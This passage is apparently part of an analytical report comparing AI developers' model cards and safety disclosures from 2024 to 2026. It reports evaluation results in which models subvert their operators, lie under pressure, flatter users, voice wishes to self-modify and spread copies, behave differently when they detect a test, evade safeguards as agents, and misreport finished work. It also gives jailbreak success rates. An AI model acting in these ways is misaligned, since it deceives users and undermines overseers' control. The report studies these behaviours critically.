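|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | None; longer technical report in June |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 days | Yes, the same month |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | Apparently 0 days | None; summary only |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | Apparently 0 days | None listed by July 2026 |
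| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 0 days (up to 13 counting cyber defenders) | Yes, more than 90 pages |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Not listed as of 5 November | Unclear | Unclear |

### Did the dispute change what Google does?

The controversy probably changed when Google publishes its model cards. Google had defended the late card by saying that 2.5 Pro was a preview, but eight months later it published a card for Gemini 3 Pro, also a preview, on the first day. That is close to what the lawmakers had asked for. Their letter may have mattered less than the criticism in April, since the Deep Think card was already out when the letter appeared. California's SB 53 could explain why the 2026 cards were on time, but it took effect in January 2026, after Gemini 3 Pro was released.

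The evidence that the dispute changed the level of detail is weaker. The Gemini 3 Pro framework report included the kind of results that critics had found lacking in April, and it came soon enough after the letter that a connection is plausible. But Google went back to summaries for 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, which it would have had little reason to do if public criticism had produced a lasting change. The Argon report came more than a year after the letter, when Google had a much stronger model to account for, new laws to satisfy and rivals whose cards ran to hundreds of pages. Any of these seems a likelier cause than the dispute over Gemini 2.5.

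## What has xAI published about Grok, and when?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems never to have published a card for Grok 3, and it published the card for Grok 4 42 days after the model. Its delays since then have ranged from none to more than five weeks. The contents of the cards have changed too. Until April 2026 xAI organised them by risk, but the two latest ones mainly describe what the model is good at.

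xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

### Six releases and their cards

| Release | First available | Date on the card | Delay | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | No card known | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | – |
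| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | Apparently 0 days | – |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026, as a beta | 7 April 2026 | 38 to 65 days | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | 20 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 days by the printed date | 17 August 2026 |

The best evidence that Grok 3 had no card is xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). It describes Grok 4.1 as an update to both Grok 4 and Grok 3, but refers only to the Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast cards when explaining its tests. xAI would probably have mentioned a Grok 3 card there if one had existed.

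The release date of Grok 4.1 comes from a directory entry, There's AI For That's *Grok 4.1*, and matches the date on the card. The release date of Grok 4.20 is less certain. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states that the model is already available in the company's web and mobile apps, but not since when. *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*, an article and a weak source, lists a beta for February 2026. If that date is right, the card appeared between 38 and 65 days after the beta began, depending on the exact day, which is uncertain. The card's statement that the model is already available rules out publication before release.

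Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026), an article for the trade site Forkast, dates the public launch to 9 July but adds that users of Cursor, a coding tool, had the model on the 8th. Anyone can sign up for Cursor, so 8 July is the better date. Park also wrote that the model had come with no card and no safety benchmarks, which was true until 14 July. By then, California's SB 53 had for six months required developers to publish a report when they deploy a model.

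Grok 4.3 may also lack a card. SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.5 with it on several benchmarks but cites no card for it. This is weak evidence, because SpaceXAI doesn't cite the Grok 4.20 card either.

### The dispute over Grok 4

In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, published eight days after the model's launch, Nolan (2025) contrasted the missing system card with Musk's long record of warnings about AI. The same month, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless. Marks acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least assessed safety before deployment and documented the results.

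Both men work for companies that gain if customers distrust Grok, as Barak acknowledged, but anyone could verify their main complaint by checking whether xAI had published a card. Pointing to their employers' records would have been a better reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o card was about twice as late as Grok 4's eventually was, and OpenAI never published one for GPT-4.1.

Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but he didn't give the results. If he was right, Marks was wrong to suggest that xAI had done nothing to assess the model before release. But Hendrycks didn't address the complaint about documentation, and outsiders couldn't tell from his reply how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities or what result would have stopped the launch.

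xAI later published scores that readers could not have inferred from Hendrycks's reply. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4 got 60% of the text-only questions right, compared with a human baseline of 22%. Hendrycks could have made the same statement if Grok 4 had scored 10%. xAI cautions that the human baselines probably underestimate experts in the particular field of each question, but users and governments would still have wanted to know in July that Grok 4 scored nearly three times the baseline. Grok 4 also solved 43% of a set of hacking challenges without guidance, but it won only 13% of games in which it had to manipulate another model into saying a codeword.

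Dangerous-capability evaluations also don't measure whether a model tells the truth. Grok 4's dishonesty rate was 43% on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when pressured to lie. That rate was a reason to publish the behavioral results too, regardless of what the weapons tests had found.

Private results can also be wrong without outsiders finding out. While testing Grok 4.1 in November 2025, xAI discovered that the refusal results in its earlier cards came only from English prompts, although the test set contains prompts in six languages. xAI found the mistake itself, but had to correct the figures publicly because it had published them.

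### The cards organised by risk

xAI divided its six-page Grok 4.1 card into the three categories of its Risk Management Framework: potential for abuse, "concerning propensities" such as lying and flattery, and dual-use capabilities, which can help with both legitimate work and attacks. xAI tested the dual-use capabilities with safeguards removed.

Some of the text makes the results sound better than they are. xAI writes that honesty training "drops the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies", but the table lists a dishonesty rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning turned on, compared with 43% for Grok 4. The rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they are wrong, rose from 7% to 19%. xAI may have been comparing Grok 4.1 with the same model before the honesty training, but a reader who skipped the tables would still conclude that Grok had become more honest, even though it did worse than Grok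 4 on this test.

The eight-page Grok 4.20 card covers the model's behavior more thoroughly than xAI's other cards. Its main parts cover malicious use, loss of control, and dual-use capabilities, which xAI assessed under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (FAIF). To assess loss of control, xAI ran an automated audit with a tool based on Petri, which Anthropic researchers helped develop. The tool builds detailed scenarios that pressure the model to misbehave.

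Grok 4.20 acted subversively against users in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4. It sometimes worked against the people operating it when it had broad powers and saw evidence of terrible harm, such as a plan to flood a village. When the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, twice the rate of Grok 4. xAI attributes this increase to the model's greater obedience to such instructions. xAI also reports that, when asked what it would do without duties or constraints, the model said it wanted to modify itself, spread copies of itself and explore the universe.

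xAI gave a brief reason for the release: with safeguards, it didn't think Grok 4.20 posed significantly more risk than earlier models. The evidence for this is mixed. On AgentHarm, a test of whether a model will carry out openly malicious tasks such as fraud, Grok 4.20 violated the rules 30% of the time, compared with 14% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. Attacks using hidden instructions succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 5%. The set-ups may have differed, although xAI doesn't mention a change. It didn't print the earlier model's results beside the new ones, so only a reader with both cards open would notice the decline.

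xAI also reused sentences from the Grok 4.1 card, and some of them no longer fit. It repeats that safety training "is able to greatly improve" resistance to attack, next to the much worse result on hidden instructions. It repeats that its input filter blocks almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but this time gives no test results for the filter. And it repeats that the model does worse than humans on a test of genetic cloning problems. That was true of Grok 4.1, which scored 46% against a human baseline of 60%, but Grok 4.20 scored 67%. The last mistake is the most serious, because it understates a biological ability that had just passed the human baseline.

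### The cards organised by capability

Three months later, SpaceXAI took a different approach in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). The card's stated "primary purpose" is to describe the model's capabilities so that readers know where it is most useful. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same stated purpose. It contains 21 pages on coding, office work, engineering, research and search, followed by 11 on safety, from hacking to self-harm.

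| Card | Length | Main organisation | Safety framework cited | Tests for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 6 pages | Risk categories | Risk Management Framework | No |
| Grok 4.20 | 8 pages | Risk categories | FAIF | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | 22 pages, 28 after revision | Capabilities, then safety topics | None | No |
| Grok 4.6 | More than 40 pages | Capabilities, then safety topics | FAIF, for biology and chemistry | No |

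The Grok 4.6 card has separate results for child safety, self-harm, radiological and nuclear requests, and long conversations in which an attacker gradually breaks down the model's safeguards. It has more pages on safety than the Grok 4.20 card has in total, although those pages contain less text and more charts.

But SpaceXAI dropped the audit for sabotage, the manipulation test and both of the agent tests on which Grok 4.20 had done badly. These were odd tests to drop, since the company promotes Grok 4.5 and 4.6 above all as agents that work on their own for long periods. A test of hacking requests and another of long-running malicious tasks partly overlap with the dropped tests, but neither measures resistance to hidden instructions.

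SpaceXAI also treats automated AI research differently from Anthropic and OpenAI, which test for it as a danger and set thresholds. The Grok cards list it among the capabilities, as "R&D enablement". SpaceXAI reports that an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to speed up its own operation. It tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which now run in the public service. The gains were small: 1.5% for writing text and 3.1% for reading it. The company presents the exercise as progress towards models that help train their successors, and doesn't say at what point such progress would call for stronger safeguards.

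The redesigned cards barely mention the framework. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.5's dangerous biological and chemical knowledge as "sub-threshold", but neither version of that card names the framework that contains the threshold. The Grok 4.6 card, as revised on 17 August, cites the FAIF again and states that the model is below the framework's thresholds for dual-use knowledge. It cites the framework only for biology and chemistry, although xAI had also applied it to hacking and manipulation in the Grok 4.20 card. The Grok 4.6 card doesn't give the threshold values, so readers can't tell from it how close the model came to them.

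The redesign also makes it harder to track Grok's behavior over time. The dishonesty rate on MASK fell from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but SpaceXAI had switched to a version of the test that no longer counts a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The cards don't show how much of the fall came from the new grading. Virology scores are also hard to compare across cards. Grok 4 scored 60% according to the Grok 4.1 card and 55% according to the Grok 4.20 card. The 60% figure excludes questions with images, which may explain the difference.

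### Corrections to the cards

SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.5 card six days after publishing it, without listing the changes. A chart in the first version showed how often models could reproduce known software vulnerabilities, with Grok 4.5 first at 80.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 last at 0%. According to a footnote, Claude had refused the task, so the chart compared Grok with its safeguards off to Claude with its safeguards on. The revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (SpaceXAI, 2026) lists Opus 4.8 at 78.1%, a figure from Anthropic's own testing without safeguards, and adds two models that beat Grok.

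Another change affected the meaning of a result but not the number. Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. In the first version, SpaceXAI wrote that it had run the test with the release safeguards on, which would mean they did little to stop the model from answering. In the second, it wrote that the test was run with no safeguards, in which case the score shows only what the model knows. The second description is more plausible because the section is about capabilities. SpaceXAI didn't acknowledge the change.

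The revision also introduced an error. It changed Grok 4.5's score on a web research test from 85.3% to 38.4%, and Opus 4.8's from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new figures match the models' scores on an unrelated database test in the same card, so someone probably pasted them into the wrong chart. In the Grok 4.6 card, Grok 4.5's score is 85.3% again.

SpaceXAI handled the Grok 4.6 card better, opening the 17 August revision with a change log. The log lists corrected results for three safety tests (self-harm, MASK and HackerBench, which checks how the model responds to hacking requests) and a benchmark of legal work. Unlike Anthropic's log for Opus 4.6, it doesn't give the old figures. Without them, readers can't tell whether the launch version of the card had shown an improvement over Grok 4.5 on self-harm and MASK, where the corrected results are slightly worse.

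The legal correction was probably less important. The corrected card gives Grok 4.6 a score of 15.8%, the same as in SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), so SpaceXAI may only have changed the card to match the post.

The log omits one discrepancy. The Grok 4.6 card lists Grok 4.5's score for reproducing vulnerabilities as 79.0%, but the earlier card listed it as 80.4%. Grok 4.6 scored 79.7%, which is slightly better than its predecessor by the newer card's figure and slightly worse by the earlier card's.

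### Did Grok 4.6 have a card?

Two outlets' accounts of Grok 4.6 do not fit the documents. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 had no system card and was the second release in a row without one. Free Systems called it the first Grok with extensive documentation.

Forkast was certainly wrong to call Grok 4.6 the second release in a row without a card. Grok 4.5 had launched without one, but its card had been out for four weeks by the time Grok 4.6 launched, and Forkast seems not to have checked again. It was probably wrong about Grok 4.6 as well, because that model's card is dated 12 August. SpaceXAI may have published the card later than that, but it dated the Grok 4.5 card six days after that model's launch, so it doesn't seem to make a habit of backdating. The revision on 17 August also implies that an earlier version was already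 out, so any delay would have been less than five days. Forkast may have missed the card because the launch post mentions the company's "widest-ever suite of pre-deployment testing" but not a card.

The Grok 4.6 card is much longer than xAI's cards for Grok 4.1 and 4.20, as Free Systems said, but the revised Grok 4.5 card was already 28 pages long. Most of the added length in the Grok 4.6 card is about capabilities, and the eight-page Grok 4.20 card has more information on deception and sabotage.

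Forkast's underlying complaint was that businesses couldn't find out how Grok fails when it works unsupervised, and the Grok 4.6 card only partly addresses this. SpaceXAI had tested whether Grok 4.5 claimed to have done work it hadn't, and reported a score of 84% for honest accounts, well ahead of the rival models it tested. It left that test out of the Grok 4.6 card. It gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and says they confirmed its findings on hacking. In the acknowledgements, SpaceXAI thanks 14 organisations for running benchmarks and sharing results, but it doesn't say which of them, if any, did the hacking tests.

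## What do Meta and the Chinese developers publish?

Meta published only a short card for its open-weight Llama 4 models, but since April 2026 it has released safety reports of more than 100 pages for some of its closed Muse models. Outside reviewers who examined DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Zhipu's GLM-4.6 in late 2025 found no mention of dangerous-capability evaluations for any of them.

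### Cards for people who download the model

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, where the card is a text file on the download page. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform adopted this format after researchers who first proposed model cards joined Hugging Face. Sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional.

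These cards are written for people who want to run or adapt the model. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* is a good example. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, on 10 August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets people use and change it freely. Hugging Face (2026) supported the model from the first day. Much of the card covers the model's design, how to fit it into a home computer's memory, how fast it runs on particular Apple and Nvidia chips, and which settings work best.

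Once people have the weights, Meta can't filter their requests, close their accounts or withdraw the model, so it advises developers to add their own guardrails and run their own safety tests. Meta tested Muse Glimmer with input and output filters, but the card includes no scores from those tests, and anyone who downloads the model can leave the filters off.

People can also reuse a card for a different model. In *Optime-30B*, the Hugging Face user arpecious reposted Meta's whole card as the description of a model with another name, without explaining whether its weights differ from Meta's. If they do, Meta's test results may not apply.

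### Meta from Llama 3 to Muse Spark

Meta released the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024 with a card and a long technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The card was brief about weapons and hacking, but the report described experiments on both. In one, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking tasks with and without the model. In another, pairs of people planned a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either.

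Meta disclosed less about the dangers of Llama 4, released in April 2025, than it had about those of Llama 3. It published a card but no comparable report. In its late 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute noted that the card mentions expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people carry out attacks with weapons, but doesn't describe the tests' scope or method. The institute found nothing in the card on automated AI research or misalignment. Meta had published a safety framework before it released Llama 4, but the card didn't place the model in any of the framework's risk categories.

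Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. *Life After Llama* reported that this worried developers who had built on Llama. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is about 160 pages long and serves as a system card. About 55 pages cover Meta's assessments of the risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with ratings before and after safeguards. The rest covers jailbreaks, the model's behavior and harmful content. Meta compares many of the scores with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, including some on which Muse Spark did worst.

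It also reported that Apollo Research had never seen a model recognize so often that it was being tested. Meta investigated and found signs that this awareness had affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

The report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the release. That may be the date of a revision, because Meta's launch-day post already describes the report's contents in the present tense.

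In that post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta said it was introducing the new reports because more advanced models need a more advanced approach to safety. It promised to share its test results, the reasons for its release decisions and where its evaluations fell short. It also said its standards apply to both open and closed frontier models, which would mean that the move away from open weights didn't cause the change.

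That is plausible, but other causes are also likely. California's SB 53 had taken effect in January, and Meta had spent the previous months rebuilding its AI work from scratch. A developer also has more to report about a closed model. Meta ran its refusal tests on the deployed system with the safeguards in place, and such results mean little for a model whose users can remove those safeguards.

### The later Muse models

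| Model | Released | Access at launch | Document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Open-weight | Card and technical report | 0 days |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open-weight | Card | 0 days |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | Safety report, about 160 pages | 20 days by the printed date |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Closed | Evaluation report, more than 100 pages | 0 days |
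| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open-weight | Card on the download page | Apparently 0 days |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed | Card; fuller safety report promised | 0 days for the card |
| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | Closed | Evaluation report | 0 days |

In June 2026 Meta published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version of Muse Spark that uses several agents to reason at greater length. The report compares this version to other companies' "deep think" modes and finds that the risk ratings stay the same. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released a similar product, GPT-5.4 Pro, without publishing separate tests.

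Meta published its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) on launch day, although a small group of outside users already had the model. Meta could no longer rule out that, without safeguards, this version would be "high risk" for cyberattacks. The report distinguishes between the model alone, the model with its safeguards, and a helpful-only version.

The Muse Spark 1.1 report's comparisons with the first Muse Spark need care. It gives the first model an attack success rate of 25.2% on StrongREJECT v2, a jailbreak test, but the original report gives 44.6%. Meta may have changed the attacks or rerun the test. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.5%, a large improvement over either figure.

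With Muse Wonder, its next flagship, Meta went back to publishing a model card first and promising a full report later. The launch post, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), links to the card. Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that the card covers the same three catastrophic risks as the Muse Spark reports and rates each as moderate or lower with protections in place. Meta said the full report, with more safety evaluations, would be available "soon", but it seems not to have appeared by 5 December, 54 days later. Google had made a similar promise about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its first card, unlike Meta's, did not include risk ratings.

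Muse Ember, a small and cheap model, had an evaluation report at launch, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

### How Meta judged an open-weight model safe

Muse Glimmer is the only open-weight model in the table released since Meta changed its approach. Its release doesn't show whether Meta holds open and closed models to the same standards, as the company says it does, because those standards come from the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers "Frontier AI", and Meta decided that Muse Glimmer was too weak to qualify. Meta assessed the model anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated all three catastrophic risks as moderate or lower.

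Meta tested Muse Glimmer directly only for chemical and biological risk. For cyberattacks and loss of control, it inferred the rating from Muse Spark, which is generally more capable and had received the same rating. This inference has the same weakness as OpenAI's argument for GPT-4.1, because a model's capability doesn't determine how it behaves. Between Muse Spark 1.0 and 1.1, the rate of misbehavior on one test of agents fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, even though the newer model was more capable. Meta also based its cyber rating for Muse Spark partly on the model's refusals and on monitoring for misuse. Meta can't monitor people who run Muse Glimmer on their own computers, and those people can retrain it to stop refusing.

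Meta concluded that releasing Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new biological or chemical threats, because the model did about as well as others of its size and it did worse than Moonshot's larger open-weight Kimi K3 on all six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. This is reasonable if the stronger model is already available to everyone, because withholding the weaker one would protect very little. But if every developer reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all the models that follow. The argument also depends on someone having tested the stronger model properly.

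### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about four kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and misalignment. It found no mention of tests for any of these risks in the disclosures for DeepSeek's R1, Zhipu's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did indicate that it ran its final safety evaluations on the version it released. R1 was released in January 2025 and all three companies have released newer models, so the comparison is evidence about their practice in 2025 rather than about their latest models.

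In September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, DeepSeek published a revised paper on the model in *Nature*, with a safety report in the supplementary material. DeepSeek tested R1 on public and internal safety benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks. It rated R1's own safety as moderate, about level with an early version of GPT-4o, and much better when combined with DeepSeek's risk control system. People who download R1 don't automatically get that system, so the first rating matters more to them. DeepSeek also warned that fine-tuning could undo the model's safety training. The report mainly covered how R1 responds to harmful requests and did not measure how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

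Moonshot was not in the institute's comparison. Its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 has a short section on how well the model and other open-weight models resist attempts to get past their refusals, which tests safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities. Meta's Muse Glimmer card gives some capability figures for Kimi K3, including a score of 48% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the 22% human baseline that xAI cites.

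These companies often disclose a good deal about how their models work. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, scores models on how available they are and how much their developers reveal about training data and methods. DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Muse Glimmer each scored 44, higher than most open models. But a developer can score well on this index without showing that it tested whether its model could help with weapons or hacking.

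Chinese developers also give safety information to the government. Since August 2023, rules have required companies to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The authorities publish lists of registered services but not the assessments. The lack of a safety section in a Chinese company's report is therefore weak evidence that the company ran no safety tests.

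It is better evidence that the company did not publish dangerous-capability evaluations. The official tests probably don't fill that gap. The technical standard issued in 2024 names 31 risks, most of which concern the content of a model's answers, such as threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass the tests while being very good at finding software vulnerabilities. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. The commitments include red-teaming, but they are voluntary.

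### What 500 open-weight cards contain

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched each card for safety-related words based on a list of risks from NIST, the US standards agency, and recorded whether the model had a licence and an acceptable use policy (rules on how people may use it).

| Found in the documentation | Models out of 500 |
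|---|---|
| Any card | 498 |
| A stated licence | 425 |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 |
| Words about information security | 288 |
| Words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | 256 |
| Words about bias | 183 |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 |

Safety content depended far more on who made the model than on how many people downloaded it. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the safety words, while Qwen cards contained few. When Chae and colleagues grouped the cards by how similar their text was, several of the groups matched particular developers. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety words. User demand evidently doesn't lead developers to document risks, at least among popular models. The sample didn't cover obscure models, so it can't show whether their cards document risks less well.

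The developer's effect may look stronger than it is, because companies reuse text across a model family. Qwen models make up 96 of the 500, so one template decision at Alibaba could affect nearly a fifth of the sample.

Counting words is also a crude measure, because one relevant word was enough for a model to count towards a category. The figure of 256 doesn't mean that developers tested half of these models for weapons risks. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections consist of general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without saying what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail. Meta's Llama 4 card contains an example of a mention that gives readers little information.

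They also found that developers rarely explain which other models influenced their own, for instance by generating training data, so someone adapting a model can't tell where its refusal behavior came from. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that starts with this history and then describes how the model behaved under realistic misuse.

Their other concern is that usage rules often have no legal force. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards don't mention it, and most Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights without such conditions. Meta used to write its usage rules into the Llama licence. It released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 and only refers to its usage policy in the card, so by this reasoning the policy now has little legal force.

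### Can outsiders' tests replace a card?

Supporters of open weights can argue that a card matters less when anyone can check the model. Outsiders can run any test for as long as they like, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. METR, by comparison, had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and needed Anthropic's cooperation. Meta compared Muse Spark with the open models DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 in its test of social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) because closed models refused too often.

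Such tests can reveal information the developer hasn't published. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded several DeepSeek models and tested them on its own servers. With a common jailbreak, a later version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

But that version of R1 had been out for four months by then. A developer that finds a serious problem before release can delay the model, but an outsider who finds it afterwards can only warn people, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Outside testing also depends on someone having the money, hardware and expertise to do it, and publishing the results. For the Muse Spark report, Meta tested three open-weight models on the practical obstacles to a chemical or biological attack but identified them only as A, B and C. Model A scored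 56.3 on the biological part, while Muse Spark, which Meta considered high-risk without safeguards, scored 50.0. The public therefore knows that a downloadable model did about as well as Muse Spark on part of this assessment, but doesn't know which model it was.

Outsiders also can't reconstruct what a developer knew when it released a model, or why it thought the risk acceptable. The argument doesn't apply to Qwen3-Max, because Alibaba never released its weights, and it may not apply to Muse Wonder either. Constantin noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026) that Meta had not said at launch whether it would publish the model's weights.

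Developers can run the most important of these tests themselves before release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to simulate what a determined attacker might do. OpenAI reported that even this version stayed below its High threshold. Meta's Muse Glimmer card includes no such test, although Meta released the full weights partly so that people could fine-tune them.

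## What do Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere publish?

Of the four, only Amazon seems to have published detailed dangerous-capability evaluations of its own models, and it did so one to three months after release. Microsoft and Cohere have written technical reports whose safety sections mostly cover harmful content. Mistral has relied on short model cards on its download pages. All four companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

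### Amazon's reports and service cards

Amazon released its first Nova models in December 2024 with a combined technical report and model card for five of them. A later posting of that report, Amazon's *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), is more than 40 pages long. About four pages cover responsible AI, including red-teaming by Amazon's staff, outside firms and automated tools. The contents list has no heading for weapons, hacking or autonomy. Most of the report is benchmark scores, many with confidence intervals.

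Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also publishes "service cards" for business customers. One of them, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, is dated 2 December 2025, the day the model launched. Its main worked example is a prompt asking the model to turn a list of a trash bag's features into a catalogue entry. AWS's description of how it tests the model includes no scores, and AWS recommends that customers run tests on their own material.

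Some of the warnings are useful. Nova 2 Lite supports more than 200 languages, but AWS intends its guardrails for only the 15 it has optimised. AWS also says parts of the card don't apply to versions customers have adapted, or to the models on Amazon's public website. AWS has a separate service card for Nova Act, which carries out tasks in a web browser, such as booking a flight.

Amazon reuses this material in its report to the OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where a passage on testing still contains the words "In this service card". For dangerous capabilities, Amazon refers the report's readers to its study of Nova Premier.

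### The Nova Premier evaluation

Nova Premier was Amazon's most capable model when it went on sale on 30 April 2025. Amazon published its safety framework report on the model, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), that July, at least 62 days later. The researchers tested Premier for the framework's three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and automated AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if its instruction helps a non-expert materially more than public tools do, enough to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Krishna and colleagues concluded that Premier was below all three thresholds and safe to release.

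They began with automated tests of scientific knowledge and compared Premier with Nova Pro, an earlier and weaker model.

| Test | Questions | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 1,273 | 82% | 84% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 408 | 63% | 66% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 108 | 34% | 48% |

Krishna and colleagues call the gains on the first two tests "modest but reliable", but by Amazon's own formula neither gain is clearly larger than chance. The first Nova report gives the 95% margin of error for a score *S* on *N* questions as 1.96 × √(*S*(1 − *S*)/*N*), which for Premier is about 2 percentage points in biology and 4.6 in chemistry. Because the two models answered the same questions, a more sensitive comparison is possible, but the evaluation doesn't include one. The 14-point gain on laboratory procedures is probably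 real, and it matters more, because repairing a failed procedure is closer to what someone making a weapon would need.

Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then asked the model 120 biology questions, and three experts scored each answer without seeing the others' scores. Premier refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It directly answered the other 78, including 44 that the experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61% failure rate, which implies that the experts marked about 72 questions that way. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

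Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. That is compatible with Amazon's finding, since the threshold requires reliable production and deployment. But it is much less reassuring than the introduction, where Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release. They don't mention any change to the safeguards in response to the 44 answers. The Nemesys study did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

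Amazon's cyber tests may understate what Premier can do. Amazon gave it 40 hacking challenges and counted only those it solved in a single response, whereas Google later allowed Gemini 3 Pro at least ten attempts at each challenge. Premier showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro but solved no more challenges. In at least one of them, Amazon's content filters stopped the model before it could write the final attack. Krishna and colleagues suggest that several other failures were also due to safety training rather than a lack of skill. If they are right, Premier could solve more challenges for someone who got past the safeguards.

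METR noticed a similar problem in its review of the tests on AI research. It read transcripts from six research tasks and found that every submission either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. It also looked at simulations in which several copies of the model worked together, and saw no sabotage or strategic deception. Filters had been active in those simulations, so METR recommended repeating some with the safeguards off. It still judged that better elicitation was unlikely to make Premier cross the threshold.

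The same simulations produced the evaluation's least flattering results. Over 100 rounds, automated judges flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents for behavior such as using tools unsafely or evading safeguards, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to Premier's capacity for "more complex interactions". That may be part of the reason, but a model that misbehaves nearly twice as often under pressure is still a less safe agent. Amazon deserves credit for publishing these figures, which it could have left out.

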